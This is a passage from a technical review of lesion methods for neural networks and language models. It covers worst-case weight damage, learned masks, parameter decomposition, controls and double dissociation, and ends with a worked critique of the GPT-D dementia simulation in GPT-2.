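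A high score also doesn't show that a weight is specific to one ability. A weight that the model needs for every sentence will score highly on arithmetic questions too. Experimenters can check for this by computing the score on unrelated texts and looking for weights that rank high only on the target task.

### Worst-case damage

Deletion allows only one change to each weight. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, asked how much harm a small step can do if it may go in any direction. For a step $a$ of length $\varepsilon$, the first-order change in the loss is

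$$\Delta L \approx a \cdot g = \varepsilon\,\lVert g \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $g$ is now the gradient for all the weights together and $\theta$ is the angle between the step and the gradient. The worst step points straight along the gradient, so $\cos\theta = 1$ and the loss rises by $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$. A random step in a space with $n$ dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, and the typical size of $\cos\theta$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$. With a billion parameters, the typical effect is therefore about 31,600 times smaller. It is also as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

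Sun and colleagues compared the worst step, which follows the gradient, with 10,000 random steps of equal length in a language model. They estimated that the gradient step would raise the loss by 0.044. In 99.5 percent of the random trials, the loss changed by less than 0.00007, about 630 times smaller. The first-order theory predicted a smaller limit of 0.000025. Curvature, which the theory leaves out, may explain the difference.

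They also damaged a transformer that translated German into English, moving each affected weight by a fixed distance. When they changed all the weights, random and worst-case damage differed only in the direction each weight moved. The table gives the BLEU scores, which measure how closely translations match a human reference. The intact model scored 35.33.

| Distance per weight | Weights changed | Random damage | Worst-case damage |
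|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | all | no clear change | 33.62 |
| 0.01 | all | 34.82 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | all | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 100 | 35.25 | 0.00 |

The layers that rescale vectors to a standard size were the most sensitive part of this transformer, while embeddings and attention were relatively robust.

These models are old and small, but the gap between random and targeted damage persists in newer ones. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 78 percent to 0 by flipping the signs of two weights. By contrast, many of the image classifiers they tested could take up to 100,000 random sign flips without a consistent loss of accuracy.

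A worst-case test is a poor model of ordinary wear or brain injury, since neither follows the gradient. The gradient also depends on the texts used to compute it, so an experimenter should measure the damage on other texts. If the gradient is close to zero, the experimenter has to find the direction of steepest curvature instead, which takes more work.

### Training a mask

Instead of scoring weights one at a time, an experimenter can learn a mask that selects a whole set. The selection can take into account what the model should retain as well as what it should lose. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) used a learned mask in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* to look for weights whose removal suppresses chosen facts.

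The difficulty is that a mask consists of yes-or-no decisions, and gradient descent can only adjust continuous numbers. Bayazit and colleagues therefore freeze the model and give each weight a trainable number $l_i$. In each training step they add random noise to $l_i$ and squash the result into a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 puts the weight in the set to remove. The probability of this is

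$$\sigma(l_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}$$

so a weight with $l_i = 0$ has an even chance, and one with $l_i = 2$ has a chance of 88 percent. The noise makes the training try out many different sets.

The threshold has no useful gradient, since a slightly higher score usually changes nothing. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator. If the score is 0.7, the model runs with the weight fully removed, but the gradient calculation treats the decision as if it were the score itself. Training can then adjust $l_i$ in small steps.

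The loss for the mask has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{size}}$$

The suppression term pushes the damaged model toward giving every token equal probability when it is asked about the target facts. Two maintenance terms penalize departures from the intact model's predictions, one on other facts and the other on ordinary text. Without them, training could suppress the target facts by destroying the model's ability to produce language. The size term is the average of $\sigma(l_i)$, which is the expected share of weights removed. Bayazit and colleagues compare the resulting mask with random masks of the same size.

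There are several variants:

- *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) stretches the scores to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clips them to between 0 and 1, so that many land exactly on 0 or 1 during training.
- *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) selects a fixed number of attention heads by keeping the highest scores across all layers.
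- *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares several designs and favors a soft mask over a hard threshold. Two of the alternatives produced pathological rankings on one task in a Qwen model.

A mask over heads needs only a few hundred trainable numbers, but a mask over weights needs one for each weight it covers. With that many, training may find a set of weights that produces the desired failure even if the model doesn't store the ability in any particular place. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that masks over individual weights may be noisy and overfit. Researchers should therefore test the mask on new questions and rephrasings, and train it again with different random seeds. If each run selects different weights, the mask can still disable the ability, but it is weak evidence of where the ability is stored.

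### Searching over combinations

Testing combinations directly avoids approximations, but a search can cover every combination only when there are few of them. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads. Testing all 10,296 pairs is feasible, but testing all 487,344 triples takes a lot of computation, and there are about 770 trillion ways to choose ten heads.

A greedy search removes the head whose removal does the most damage, tests the remaining 143 with that head gone, and repeats the process. Finding ten heads this way takes only 1,395 test runs. But like a sweep, a greedy search can miss two heads that compensate for each other's removal. One remedy is to test all pairs first. Some researchers use a classifier to guide the search.

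### Splitting weights into removable components

All these methods damage units defined by the architecture, such as weights, heads and layers, but the model's computations may not follow those boundaries. Parameter decomposition tries to find better units by splitting the weights into components so that the model uses only a few of them on any given text. An experimenter should be able to remove the others, in any combination, without changing the output on that text.

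*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach with components that could each span the whole network, which took a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory needed by splitting each matrix into simple pieces and testing what happens when random pieces are removed. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended that method to small transformers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of the smallest GPT-2.

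Each matrix becomes a sum of subcomponents, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$, which have the same form as the terms in low-rank truncation. Here, however, there can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, and training chooses them by their effect on the model's output. A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1 (not a gradient here). The training then multiplies the subcomponent by

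$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 may shrink by any amount or disappear. The training rewards low importance values but also requires the output to stay close to the original. It chooses some values of $r_c$ at random and others by adversarial optimization, which looks for the most harmful combination.

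Removing all the unimportant subcomponents together would be too weak a test. Two of them might have opposite effects that cancel, and the test would miss the harm done by removing only one. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that would pass this test while explaining nothing, with a separate component for every training text, built to reproduce the right output for that text alone. Requiring that every combination of unimportant components can be removed without harm rules this out, because any components left in place for other texts would interfere.

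The decomposition produced about 10,000 active subcomponents, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. The original model had a loss of 2.71 (a perplexity of 15.0). Randomly and partially removing the unimportant subcomponents raised the loss to 2.84 (a perplexity of 17.1). Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised it to 2.94 (a perplexity of 18.9). The original model had reached that loss after about 12 percent of its training computation, so the removed subcomponents were not negligible.

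Adversarial removals did far more harm, even though they were limited to what the importance estimates left free to change. The table shows the KL divergence from the original model's predictions as the optimizer took more steps to find a harmful combination.

| Optimization steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the strongest attacks made the predictions much worse than blind guessing.

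Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. Suppose 10,000 unused subcomponents each add a stray contribution of +0.01 or −0.01 to some value. With random signs, the total is typically around 1 in size. An optimizer that removes all the negative contributions leaves a total of about 50, although no single subcomponent matters. To limit this, they made the optimizer use the same values of $r_c$ for all 128 texts in a batch. The decomposition still failed, and they write that they would like it to be more robust.

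For now, a low importance value is a prediction that experimenters have to test. Lesions that remove a few subcomponents are more likely to behave as expected than lesions that remove the combinations an optimizer finds, but nobody knows how much robustness is enough. Researchers have also yet to show that the method works on models of the size that most lesion studies use.

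## Measuring the loss and ruling out false explanations

Measuring only accuracy after a lesion can make a general decline look selective, or hide a loss until it is nearly complete. Taking four measurements at every level of damage, starting with the intact model, guards against most of these mistakes.

### What to record

Perplexity on ordinary text measures general harm and needs no answer key. Task accuracy measures whether the model can still do a particular task. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, measured both in pruned models with up to 33 billion parameters. They relied mainly on exact-match accuracy, the share of questions for which the output matches a reference answer, because it measures task ability directly.

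The probability of the correct answer often changes before accuracy does. Suppose a lesion lowers the probability of "Apple" from 0.9 to 0.5, and the next most likely answer has 0.3. The model still answers correctly, so accuracy stays the same, but the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, fall from 2.2 to 0.

The type of error is the hardest to measure, because a person or a model has to classify the outputs. Roll and colleagues had a Gemini model check each output for 21 symptoms. A second model agreed with 93.6 percent of its judgments in a sample, but two scorers who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time by chance. For one common symptom, the agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was only 0.07.

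Errors also depend on how the model generates text. Always choosing the most probable token encourages loops. When Roll and colleagues added some randomness and a penalty for repetition, the loops caused by damage to Gemma's gate matrices disappeared. Some errors are present before any damage, so lesioned models need to be compared with intact ones. In free-form answers, repetition, stock phrases and off-topic replies occurred at an average rate of 33.4 percent in the lesioned models and 32.3 percent in the intact ones.

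### Correcting for chance

A multiple-choice score includes lucky guesses, which hide part of the loss. The surviving share of an ability is

$$r = \frac{A_{\text{damaged}} - c}{A_{\text{intact}} - c}$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $c$ is the score from guessing. Suppose a lesion lowers accuracy on four-choice questions from 70 to 40 percent. The model keeps 40/70, or 57 percent, of its raw accuracy. Guessing gives 25 percent, so it keeps only 15/45, or 33 percent, of its accuracy above chance.

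This correction for guessing matters most when comparing tasks. If accuracy falls from 90 to 55 percent, the model keeps 61 percent of its ability on open-answer questions, where guessing scores close to zero. It keeps 46 percent on four-choice questions and 12.5 percent on yes-or-no questions.

The formula assumes that a model without the answer picks evenly among the options. A damaged model may always pick "A", and its score is then the share of questions whose answer is A. Rotating the correct answer through all the positions solves this. A damaged model may also reply with none of the options. If half its replies are unusable and the rest are guesses, it scores 12.5 percent, which is below chance. The experimenter can count unusable replies separately or compare the probabilities that the model gives to the four options.

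Correcting for chance also magnifies sampling error. With 100 questions, a score of 40 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 10 points. Even if the intact score is known exactly, the surviving share in the first example could be from 12 to 55 percent. With 1,000 questions, the range narrows to 27 to 40 percent.

### Reading a damage curve

A damage curve plots performance against the severity of the damage, showing where the decline begins, how steep it is and where it levels off. Jin and colleagues define the start of the decline as the largest share of weights a model can lose while keeping at least 95 percent of its intact accuracy. On one set of open-ended trivia questions, that share averaged 30 percent across four models. On four-choice questions with an intact score of 70 percent, a relative fall of 5 percent removes 7.8 percent of the accuracy above chance, so the threshold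 should apply to scores corrected for chance.

An experiment by Plaut and Shallice shows why damage should be tested at more than one severity. They trained a network to pronounce 20 concrete and 20 abstract written words by way of their meanings. The words came in pairs that differed by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". Like Hinton and Shallice's network, theirs had clean-up units beside the direct pathway from letters to meaning. Plaut and Shallice removed connections at random, making 50 lesions at each location and severity. The table gives the percentage of words read correctly after damage to the first stage of the direct pathway or to the connections into the clean-up units.

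| Connections removed | Direct: concrete | Direct: abstract | Clean-up: concrete | Clean-up: abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.0 | 50.8 | 91.2 | 87.0 |
| 20% | 52.7 | 25.4 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 4.4 | 43.5 | 56.4 |
| 70% | 7.4 | 1.5 | 28.4 | 42.7 |

Scores for concrete and abstract words did not differ significantly under clean-up damage until the damage was severe, when abstract words scored 13 to 14 points higher. Testing only up to 20 percent damage would have missed this difference.

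In language models too, a small mismatch in severity can be mistaken for a difference between parts of the model. Roll and colleagues measured a distance of 3.73 percentage points between the symptom rates after attention lesions and those after feed-forward lesions, almost the same as the typical change from one severity level to the next (3.68). They compared lesions of equal severity, but if such lesions do more harm in one part than in the other, that difference in harm alone could produce a distance of this size. Their additional comparisons therefore matter, because they matched lesions by their effect on the model's predictions.

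### Floors, ceilings and hidden margins

After damage to the direct pathway, the accuracy gap between concrete and abstract words shrinks from 27 points at 20 percent severity to 6 points at 70 percent. This is a floor effect, because only 1.5 percent of abstract words are still correct at 70 percent severity and that figure can hardly fall further. The ratio of concrete to abstract accuracy grows from about 2 to 1 to about 5 to 1. Plaut and Shallice avoided both extremes by analyzing only lesions that left between 15 and 85 percent of all words correct.

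Ceiling effects are harder to notice, because two tasks with perfect scores can have very different safety margins. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained small networks on regular patterns and exceptions and counted an output as correct if it was within 0.1 of its target. For a target of 1, this means log-odds of at least 2.2. Suppose two items are both correct, one with log-odds of 10 and the other with 3. If a lesion halves every signal, they fall to 5 and 1.5, and only the second item fails. Accuracy then shows a perfect dissociation, even though both items lost the same proportion of their log-odds.

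Throughout his simulations, Bullinaria found that the items the network learned first ended training furthest from the threshold and generally survived the most damage. An ability may therefore withstand a lesion just because the model learned it especially well.

### Controls

| Control | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Random lesions of the same size | Any loss of this size would have done the same |
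| Several random seeds | The result came from one unusual draw |
| An unrelated task of similar difficulty | The whole model got worse |
| A test of basic fluency | The model can no longer follow a question or produce a sentence |
| The same questions with the answer in the prompt | The model has lost the ability to answer, not the fact |
| New questions, if test results guided the choice of lesion | The experimenter picked a lucky result |

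Scattering a random lesion of the same size over the whole model tests whether the number of lost weights explains the targeted lesion's effect, while zeroing another whole matrix tests whether the location does. Suppose a model has 100 matrices of equal size and the targeted lesion zeroes one of them. Scattering the same number of zeros over the whole model removes only 1 percent of each matrix's weights. By the square-root rule, each matrix then receives a dose of about 0.1, compared with 1 for the zeroed matrix. In Gemma, Roll and colleagues found that targeted lesions shortened the answers and reduced the variety of words, while random lesions with the same number of parameters did not.

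Repeating a lesion with different random masks shows how much the result depends on which weights were hit. In 480 scored outputs from Gemma, lesions in different kinds of matrix differed only 1.27 times as much as repeated lesions in the same matrix. Testing whether a result holds for other models of the same design requires separately trained networks. Hinton and Shallice's advantage for food words, for example, disappeared in a second network. Plaut and Shallice found similar instability when they varied the design slightly. After damage to the same set of connections, one network read animal words more than 20 times as well as body parts, while another had its largest gap between a different pair of categories.

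The model needs to have learned the unrelated task about as well as the target task. Bullinaria gives the example of a 1993 network by Marchman that produced past tenses. Damage seemed to affect regular verbs more than irregular ones, the reverse of what Bullinaria found in his own networks. But Marchman had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often. When Bullinaria presented some exceptions 20 times as often as some regular items, the frequent exceptions also proved more robust. In a language model, an experimenter can match tasks by accuracy before damage and by the log-odds of the correct answers, and also by frequency if the training texts are public.

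Roll and colleagues tested fluency with simple prompts, including requests to repeat a word such as "house" and yes-or-no questions such as whether people cut grass with an axe. For factual questions, putting the answer in the prompt is a closer control than a fluency test, though the model might still answer from memory. Jin and colleagues also used prompts containing a made-up answer that contradicts the real one, so a model that gives the made-up answer must have taken it from the prompt.

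An experimenter who tries many lesions and reports the best needs to retest it on new questions. Suppose 100 lesions all leave true accuracy at 50 percent, and the experimenter tests each on 100 questions. If the errors are independent, the lowest score will average about 37 percent by chance. On new questions, the model with that lesion will score about 50 percent. Chance exaggerates the best result more as the number of candidates grows, and the GPT-2 dementia study selected among 4,096 lesion patterns.

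None of these controls excludes self-repair, which can hide a part's contribution, or the possibility of recovering a seemingly deleted fact by other means.

### Lost information or disrupted processing?

Zeroing a part puts the rest of the model in states that never occurred in training. The model may then fail because these states disrupt the later layers, even if the information it needs is still there.

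In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) examine this objection for experiments that remove words from a model's input instead of damaging its parameters. They imagine a model that has learned to classify single words as positive or negative. An experimenter then replaces a word with a mask token. Because the token never appeared in training, the model's answer depends largely on its starting weights and training settings.

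Hase and colleagues accept that replacing the word caused the change in the answer, but they object to the interpretation, because people expect such a test to reveal what the model learned from its data. Likewise, a lesion certainly causes the failure that follows it, but the failure may depend on the model's random initialization. Their remedy is to include inputs with missing words in training, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six datasets. An experimenter could also train a language model with parts missing, but would then be studying a different model.

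Researchers can also replace the missing part with something less disruptive than zero. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can do harm. Deletion removes information about the current text. Spoofing adds false information, so that later layers process the text as if it were a different one, or in a way that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant output that does the least harm. No constant carries information about the text, so zero and the best constant delete the same amount, and any extra harm from zero must come from spoofing.

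Li and Janson compared replacements in the smallest GPT-2, using prompts in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives someone an apple, and the model has to name John. For the median attention head or feed-forward layer, the best constant did 11.1 percent as much harm as zero, 33.0 percent as much as the component's mean output, and 17.7 percent as much as its output from another prompt. Zeroing also distorted the ranking of components. Li and Janson compared each ranking with one from a gentler test, which used the component's output from the same prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zeroing and 0.91 for the best constant.

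These figures come from activation experiments on one narrow task, so the spurious share of the harm in a given lesion study may not be eight ninths. But an experimenter who deletes a head by zeroing its output weights can easily add a constant vector in its place and see how much of the deficit remains. The head's mean output is the simplest choice, though it can be unnatural too. If the output points one way for questions and the opposite way for statements, the mean lies near zero, a value the head may never produce.

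Replacing individual weights with a mean is a weaker check. Roll and colleagues present it as an answer to the objection, but replacing weights with the mean of the whole matrix is nearly the same as zeroing them. Row and column means are a stricter test, and they preserved the results less well. On a scale where 1 is identical, the pattern of differences between key-matrix and feed-forward lesions had a similarity of 0.81 to the pattern after zeroing when whole-matrix means were used, but only about 0.4 with row and column means.

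Milder damage also helps, because it keeps the model's internal states closer to normal. If a model loses facts while its fluency and perplexity barely change, general disruption is an unlikely cause. But disruption explains the loss as well as the removal of stored information does if the model loses facts only when everything else fails too. Mild damage that has no effect is weak evidence that the information is stored elsewhere, since most of it may still be in place.

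Roll and colleagues respond to the objection mainly by claiming less, treating each lesion as a stress test. This fully answers the objection for questions about robustness, because a model that fails after its parameters are rounded is broken, whatever the mechanism. A claim about where a model stores its knowledge still needs the tests with replacement values and milder damage.

### Double dissociation

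Suppose an intact model correctly answers 90 percent of factual questions and 90 percent of grammar questions. The questions are open-ended, so guessing scores nothing. The table shows the model's scores after four different lesions.

| Lesion | Facts | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 85 |
| B | 85 | 45 |
| C (mild) | 80 | 60 |
| D (severe) | 20 | 40 |

Lesion A alone is a single dissociation, which might arise simply because factual questions are more fragile, so that any damage harms them first. Lesion B rules out this explanation because it has the reverse effect, so A and B together form a double dissociation.

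After lesion C, the model does better on facts than on grammar, and after lesion D it does better on grammar than on facts. But D does more harm than C on both tasks, so damage to a single shared resource could produce this result. This would happen if, as damage increases, grammar suffers early and then declines slowly, while facts hold up at first and then collapse. Bullinaria calls this a resource artifact. A pair of lesions rules this out only if each does more harm than the other on one of the tasks, as A and B do.

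Neurologists have traditionally taken a double dissociation as evidence of separate modules. Bullinaria describes one patient who could read regular words and invented words perfectly but only 47 percent of irregular words, and another who could read 90 percent of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. Many researchers concluded that the brain has one system for looking up known words and another for applying spelling rules.

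### Opposite deficits without separate modules

Plaut and Shallice's network produced a double dissociation that passes the test for ruling out a resource artifact. Removing 20 percent of the connections at the start of the direct pathway left the network reading 52.7 percent of concrete words and 25.4 percent of abstract words correctly. Removing 70 percent of the connections into the clean-up units left it reading 28.4 percent of concrete words and 42.7 percent of abstract words correctly. Bullinaria reports the same pattern in two patients. One read 67 percent of concrete words and 13 percent of abstract words, and the other read 36 percent of concrete words and 55 percent of abstract words.

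Yet the network has no separate modules for concrete and abstract words. Both kinds of word use both pathways, but to different degrees. Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words an average of 18.2 features of meaning and abstract words only 4.7. The richer patterns activate the clean-up units strongly, so the network can still handle concrete words when the direct pathway is damaged. Abstract words get little help from the clean-up units and depend on the direct pathway. When severe damage disables the clean-up units, the network does worse on most concrete words but can still handle many abstract words through the direct pathway.

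Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, argued more directly against the traditional inference. Random lesions of the same pathway left some networks worse at abstract words and others worse at concrete words, so opposite deficits can come from damage to the same pathway. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that such cases can be the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose damage harms two abilities equally on average, but the gap between their scores varies from lesion to lesion with a standard deviation of 8 points. Among 500 lesions, about three will have a gap of at least 20 points in one direction, and about three in the other. If an experimenter reports one of each, they will look like a convincing double dissociation but provide no evidence of specialization. Repeating the lesions in the same two places with new masks would expose the mistake.

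Bullinaria argues that some double dissociations also arise because networks are too small. In his network with 30 intermediate units, a single unit's contribution to an output was often larger than the total, because other contributions partly cancelled it. Removing that unit could abruptly change the answer. This was rare with 100 units, and in larger networks the apparent double dissociations became single ones. Language models are much larger, but flipping the signs of two weights can still disable one with 30 billion parameters.

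He sees no real conflict with Plaut, because the two damaged places in Plaut's network do contribute differently to the two kinds of word. The disagreement is largely about whether to call such places modules. A double dissociation that holds up across masks and new questions therefore still supports the claim that the lesions differ in kind and that the two tasks depend on the damaged parts in different ways. It doesn't show that each task has its own separate part of the model, or that the model is divided along the lines the experimenter chose. *Commentary on Thomas* makes a similar point about categories that experimenters define. In Plaut and Shallice's network, the difference that mattered was the number of features, and "concrete" and "abstract" were only labels for it.

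Even a single dissociation can be informative if a theory rules it out. Chater, who doubts that double dissociations reveal modules, gives the example of patients who can read whole words but not invented ones, a pattern that some network models of reading have trouble reproducing. The theory that all of a language model's abilities draw on one shared resource in the same way implies that they fail in the same order wherever the damage falls, so one replicated exception would refute it.

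## A worked study: simulating dementia in GPT-2

In 2022, Li and colleagues damaged the smallest GPT-2 to see whether its language would resemble that of people with Alzheimer's disease. They called the damaged copy GPT-D, and by comparing it with the original they could tell patients' speech from healthy people's fairly well. But the result is weak evidence about where GPT-2 stores the meanings of words, for reasons that apply to any study that searches for a lesion with a desired effect.

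### Two models, two perplexities

Clinicians often ask people with suspected dementia to describe the Cookie Theft picture, a drawing of two children stealing cookies while their mother washes dishes. Patients tend to repeat themselves, leave out parts of the scene and use vague words such as "thing".

Before GPT-D, researchers trained one language model on healthy people's descriptions and another on patients' descriptions, then compared the two models' perplexities on a new transcript. Cohen and Pakhomov (2020), in *A Tale of Two Perplexities*, investigated why this works. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy speaker, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC was 0.80 for perplexity under the healthy-speech model alone, 0.64 for perplexity under the patient-speech model alone, and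 0.92 for the difference between the two perplexities.

Cohen and Pakhomov's explanation is word frequency. People with Alzheimer's disease gradually lose access to rare words and use common ones instead. Cohen and Pakhomov tested both models on six versions of an artificial Cookie Theft description, in which increasingly common words replaced the original ones ("mother" became "woman" and then "she"). The patient-speech model had higher perplexity than the healthy-speech model on the versions with the rarest words and lower perplexity on those with the most common words. The two models' perplexities also showed opposite trends on real transcripts, which is why the difference between them works better than either perplexity alone.

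Word order may add little, since Cohen and Pakhomov cite a 2018 network that did not use it and still reached an AUC of 0.91. All these scores may also be too high, because the patients in DementiaBank, the public archive that supplied the transcripts, on average were eight years older and had two fewer years of schooling than the healthy speakers.

### The hypothesis and the lesion

Researchers have far too little speech from dementia patients to train a large language model. Li and colleagues therefore used GPT-2 as the model of healthy speech and a damaged copy of it as the model of patients' speech. They thought the semantic information lost in dementia might be localized to particular layers, in which case damaging those layers would simulate the loss.

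In each chosen layer, the researchers zeroed half the columns of the value matrix. They picked this matrix because it determines the content that attention passes on. They also tried zeroing 25, 75 and 100 percent of the columns, but 50 percent generally worked best. At that level, damaging nine layers zeroes about 2.7 million weights, or 2 percent of the model.

Li and colleagues describe the lesion in two conflicting ways, so anyone repeating the study has to work out which one they used. GPT-2 stores the value weights of a layer's 12 heads side by side, with 64 columns for each head, so zeroing the first half of the columns silences six heads (apart from constant terms) and leaves the other six intact. They describe the lesion this way in one place, but elsewhere they write that they removed half of each head, which would weaken all 12 without silencing any. They also report that zeroing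 random columns gave worse results in preliminary tests. If the main lesion silenced whole heads, that comparison is between losing some heads completely and weakening all of them, and it provides very little evidence about whether the choice of columns mattered.

To find the right layers, they first damaged each of the 12 layers alone. They then damaged the first layer, the first two, and so on up to all 12. Finally, they tried all $2^{12}$, or 4,096, possible combinations of layers, including the one with no damage.

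For every transcript they computed the ratio

$$\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{GPT-2}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{GPT-D}}}$$

Suppose a healthy person's description has a perplexity of 30 in GPT-2 and 60 in GPT-D, a ratio of 0.5. If a patient's description has perplexities of 50 and 62.5, the ratio is 0.8, and any cutoff between 0.5 and 0.8 classifies both speakers correctly. The method works as long as the damage raises perplexity by a smaller factor for patients' speech than for healthy speech, even if GPT-D predicts patients' speech worse than GPT-2 does.

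### How well it worked

Li and colleagues used 108 transcripts from the ADReSS benchmark to choose their lesions and 48 others to test them. ADReSS is a subset of DementiaBank with equal numbers of patients and healthy speakers, matched for age and gender. They also ran five-fold cross-validation, choosing the lesion on four fifths of the speakers, testing it on the rest, and repeating this until every speaker had been in a test group.

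| Lesion | Test | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nine layers | 48 test transcripts | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Best of the 4,096 combinations | 48 test transcripts | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Best cumulative lesion | Cross-validation | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Best combination | Cross-validation | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Best single layer | ADReSS | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The best single layers in the other two collections had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.71. Zeroing a random half of the embedding matrix's rows left the AUC close to chance, even though this removed seven times as many weights as the nine-layer lesion.

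The test accuracy of 0.85 means that 41 of the 48 transcripts were on the correct side of the cutoff. With so few transcripts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 73 to 93 percent, and the cross-validated accuracy of 0.68 suggests that the test set was favorable by chance. A rival method, which fine-tuned the older language model BERT on the training transcripts, averaged 83.3 percent, or 40 out of 48. Li and colleagues set the cutoff where the error rates for patients and healthy speakers were equal, which requires knowing the test speakers' diagnoses. A clinic would have to set the cutoff beforehand and would probably do somewhat worse.

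The exhaustive search shows that the combination that does best on training data may do no better on new data. Its 4,096 combinations include all 12 cumulative lesions, so the one it selected must have done at least as well as the nine-layer lesion on the training transcripts. On the test transcripts, it got five fewer right than the nine-layer lesion, although the AUCs were almost equal.

The most impressive result is the transfer to conversation. Li and colleagues took the nine-layer lesion, chosen on picture descriptions, and applied it to interviews about health and other everyday topics with 234 people with dementia and 48 without. The AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.64 for BERT fine-tuned on the same picture descriptions. In the opposite direction, from conversation to picture descriptions, the two methods did about equally well, at 0.70 and 0.71. Fitting millions of parameters to the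 156 ADReSS transcripts evidently teaches BERT details specific to the picture, and the lesion avoids this. However, the interviews with dementia patients were about 70 percent longer on average. A model usually predicts better when it has more preceding text, so length could have affected the ratios.

### What the damaged model wrote

Li and colleagues also had both models continue sentences from a Cookie Theft description. Given a sentence about two children and their mother in the kitchen, GPT-2 wrote about a little girl who was "not very good at math or science". GPT-D's continuation included "they have no one parent's daughter or son of sister to father".

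GPT-D's text was more repetitive than GPT-2's. With the nine-layer lesion, different words made up 50 percent of the total, compared with 72 percent for GPT-2. Both models ran with the same repetition penalty, so the decoding settings don't explain the gap. The evidence on word frequency is mixed. Li and colleagues generated text with five lesions, each the best for a particular collection and design. Three made the model use words that were significantly more common. The other two made no significant difference, though one led to slightly rarer words.

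Like the damaged model, people with dementia repeat words and favor common ones. But a model might do both after almost any damage that deprives it of context, because common words are the safest predictions without context. Li and colleagues compared the damaged model only with the intact one. To show that the resemblance to dementia is specific to this lesion, they would also have needed to test other lesions that raise perplexity by the same amount.

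### Why this doesn't locate semantic knowledge

Li and colleagues chose the nine layers because damaging them separated patients from healthy speakers, which makes the lesion useful for classification. The lesion would also be evidence about where GPT-2 stores meaning if the same layers gave the best separation every time and that separation depended on a loss of meaning, but there are good reasons to doubt both conditions.

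The best layers to damage differed between datasets. In the cumulative design, the best lesion covered the first nine layers for ADReSS, the first five for DementiaBank as a whole and the first three for conversation, although ADReSS is part of DementiaBank and uses the same picture. In the combination design, the best lesions for picture descriptions and for conversation each covered eight of the 12 layers and shared only four, the minimum possible. Li and colleagues had expected different kinds of speech to favor different lesions, but a simpler reading is that many lesions work about equally well and which one scores best depends on the particular speakers in a small sample.

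The separation may depend on word frequency rather than meaning. When Li and colleagues ran the six artificial descriptions through their models, the ratio rose with each increase in word frequency. A lesion that only makes rare words less predictable would produce this pattern and separate patients from healthy speakers, even if it removed no knowledge of what a mother or a stool is.

*A Systematic Review of NLP for Dementia* (Peled-Cohen and Reichart, 2024) describes a follow-up to GPT-D in which a degraded model had lower perplexity than GPT-2 on picture descriptions by dementia patients and young children, but higher perplexity on those by children over eight. Young children haven't lost their semantic knowledge, so the degraded model seems to suit simple language in general, not just the language of dementia patients.

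A direct test would give the damaged model questions about meaning, such as whether a stool is a piece of furniture, and grammar questions of similar difficulty, with the usual controls for a selected lesion. Li and colleagues did none of this, and they warn against treating GPT-D as an accurate model of human language or of any particular disease.

The question is still open for newer systems. Guerne (2026), in *Thesis proposal*, plans to alter language models gradually until they mimic Alzheimer's disease, and to check the result against recordings of brain activity. He aims to match GPT-D's 85 percent accuracy, and notes that no evidence yet connects the internal changes in successful detectors with the changes in patients' brains. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) simulates aphasia in 11 models up to Qwen3.5. It also selects lesions by how a classifier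 trained on clinical speech labels the output, so its simulations need the same caution.

### The sequel on four sizes of GPT-2

Some people whose brains show all the signs of Alzheimer's disease die without having any symptoms. One explanation is cognitive or brain reserve, the idea that a larger or more efficient brain can lose more before symptoms appear. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Too Big to Fail*, asked whether larger language models have something similar, which they call "artificial neural reserve".

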